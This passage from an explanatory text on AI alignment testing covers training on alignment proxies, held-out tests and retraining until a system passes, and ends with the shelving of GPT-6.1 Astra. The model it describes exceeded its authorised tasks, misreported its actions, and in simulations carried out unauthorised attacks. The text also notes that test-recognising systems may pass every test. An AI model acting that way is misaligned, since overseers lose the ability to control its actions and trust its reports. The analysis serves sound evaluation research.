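He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it really speaks French. Bob puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, and pays someone who has looked up the translation.

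But training on a test can also raise $q$. The factory's developer trained on (1,1,1) → 0, the same test that an inspector would use. This did no harm, because any unit that fitted the normal week and passed that test also met the specification. Training on a test can do harm when a misaligned system can pass it.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that even an imperfect test can be worth training on. The odds that a passing system is aligned are

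$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1}{b}$$

if aligned systems always pass. With $q = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, they are about 11 to 1. If training on the test raises $b$ to 0.1, $q$ has to rise to about 53% to keep the same odds. The reply suggests that this could happen early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming. It relies on hypothetical cases, which show that training on a test can help but not how often it does.

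The developer can train on some tests and hold others out until training ends. Training on the first group may raise $q$, and the second group can still measure the result because the model was not trained to pass it. The held-out tests need to differ in kind from the ones used in training. If both groups consist of questions about whether the model would lie, a model that learns the expected answer to one will probably pass the other. The result from Deckenbach and colleagues suggests that descriptions of the tests also have to stay out of the training text.

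Several held-out tests are better than one if they catch different misaligned systems. If two independent tests each miss 10% of misaligned systems, only 1% of those systems will pass both. The tests aren't independent if the same misaligned systems tend to pass both, and a system that recognises tests may pass every test.

Holding tests back is also less useful to a developer who can do only one training run, because there is no second system to deploy if the first one fails. According to the reply to MacDermott, the effect of training on $q$ matters more in this case than keeping the test accurate.

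### Retraining until a system passes

If the developer reruns the same recipe independently and never uses the test results to change anything, $q$ and $b$ stay the same. A system that passes on the fiftieth attempt is then as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first, provided the developer knows both numbers.

In practice nobody knows $q$, and each failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose $b$ is 0.01 and the developer thinks $q$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.001. A system that passes on the first run is 84% likely to be aligned. A system that passes only after 20 failures is 55% likely to be aligned, because a long series of failures is much more likely when $q$ is 0.001. The reply to MacDermott makes the same point about trying different ideas. If one idea fails, the others become less promising, because they tend to come from the same community and rest on the same understanding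 of AI.

Even if $q$ is zero, enough retraining will probably produce a system that passes. With $b = 0.01$, the chance that at least one of 90 systems passes is about 60%.

A developer who adjusts the training procedure to avoid each failure is training against the test, only more slowly than gradient descent would. This can raise $q$ if the adjustment fixes the cause, or raise $b$ if it only removes the signs that the test detects. MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and can overfit this way, but considers it a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. The theorems of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply only to a system that the developer finalized before the test. If the results influence which system the developer keeps, a valid estimate requires fresh tests or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

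### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI finished the model and planned to release it in October, but shelved it in September 2026 after internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, didn't name.

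If these tests always pass aligned systems, the rejection shows that this run produced a misaligned one by OpenAI's standard. The recipe's success probability $q$ was therefore below 1, but a single failed run is compatible with a success rate of up to 95% at the usual confidence level. Outsiders don't know how many other versions OpenAI trained or how much their recipes differed. The case doesn't rule out that some recipe would have produced a model that met the standard.

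OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the tests can catch a model its developer wanted to release, and that OpenAI was willing to act on the result. It doesn't show how many misaligned models would pass, which is what $b$ measures. Two sets of tests ranked the released predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

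OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The refinement could raise $q$ if OpenAI finds the cause. One possible cause is that training made the model more persistent, since it also became less likely to stop before a task was complete. But if OpenAI refines the model until it passes the two evaluations it failed, passing them will be weaker evidence than it would have been the first time. Stronger evidence would have to come from evaluations that OpenAI didn't use to guide the refinement.
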